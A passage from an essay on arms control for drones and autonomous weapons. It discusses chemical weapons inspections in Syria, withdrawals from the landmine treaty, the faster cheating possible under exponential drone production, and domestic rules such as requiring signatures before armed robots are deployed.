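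The chemical inspectors have had failures too. In Syria, they were much better at checking declared sites than at finding hidden ones. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, and inspectors verified the destruction of all 27 production facilities it declared. But in September 2024 the inspectorate still did not consider Syria's declaration accurate and complete, according to the United Nations' *Threat of Mass-Destruction Weapons in Space, New Technology in Military Domain*. After Bashar al-Assad fell, the inspectorate said that more than 100 other sites might have belonged to the programme.

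Drones, like chemical weapons, need factories and supplies that inspectors can visit and count. Their software is more like biological weapons, which a small laboratory can develop in secret using knowledge that also serves medicine. But most armies want drones, unlike chemical or biological weapons. Chemical weapons had limited military value by the 1990s, so governments lost little by giving them up, whereas Ukraine would risk its survival by giving up drones.

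### Limits that bind only those who comply

Opponents of limits argue that honest countries would disarm while dishonest ones kept building. Recent experience with landmines supports this argument. Russia never joined the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines and has used them heavily in Ukraine. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland, which all border Russia, left the treaty between December 2025 and February 2026. Supporters of an autonomous weapons treaty may face the same problem if they take it outside the CCW to escape the veto, as happened with landmines and cluster munitions.

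Cheating on a treaty is more dangerous when production can grow quickly. Suppose two countries begin with equal drone output, and one secretly starts to expand. Inspectors need six months to prove it, and the other country needs another year to start expanding its own plants. After those 18 months, the cheating country is producing eight times as much as its rival if its output doubles every six months, or about 2.8 times as much if it doubles every year. A treaty on replicating factories would therefore need faster inspections than earlier arms treaties, or would have to let each side keep enough idle plants to respond.

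This argument is much stronger against limits on how many weapons a country owns than against limits on how its government may use them at home. A country that requires three signatures before armed robots enter its capital can keep as many drones at the border as before, and it doesn't need Russia or China to adopt the same rule. The rule could slow the country's defense if an invasion reached the capital, because the defenders might have to find three authorized signers before the robots could move.
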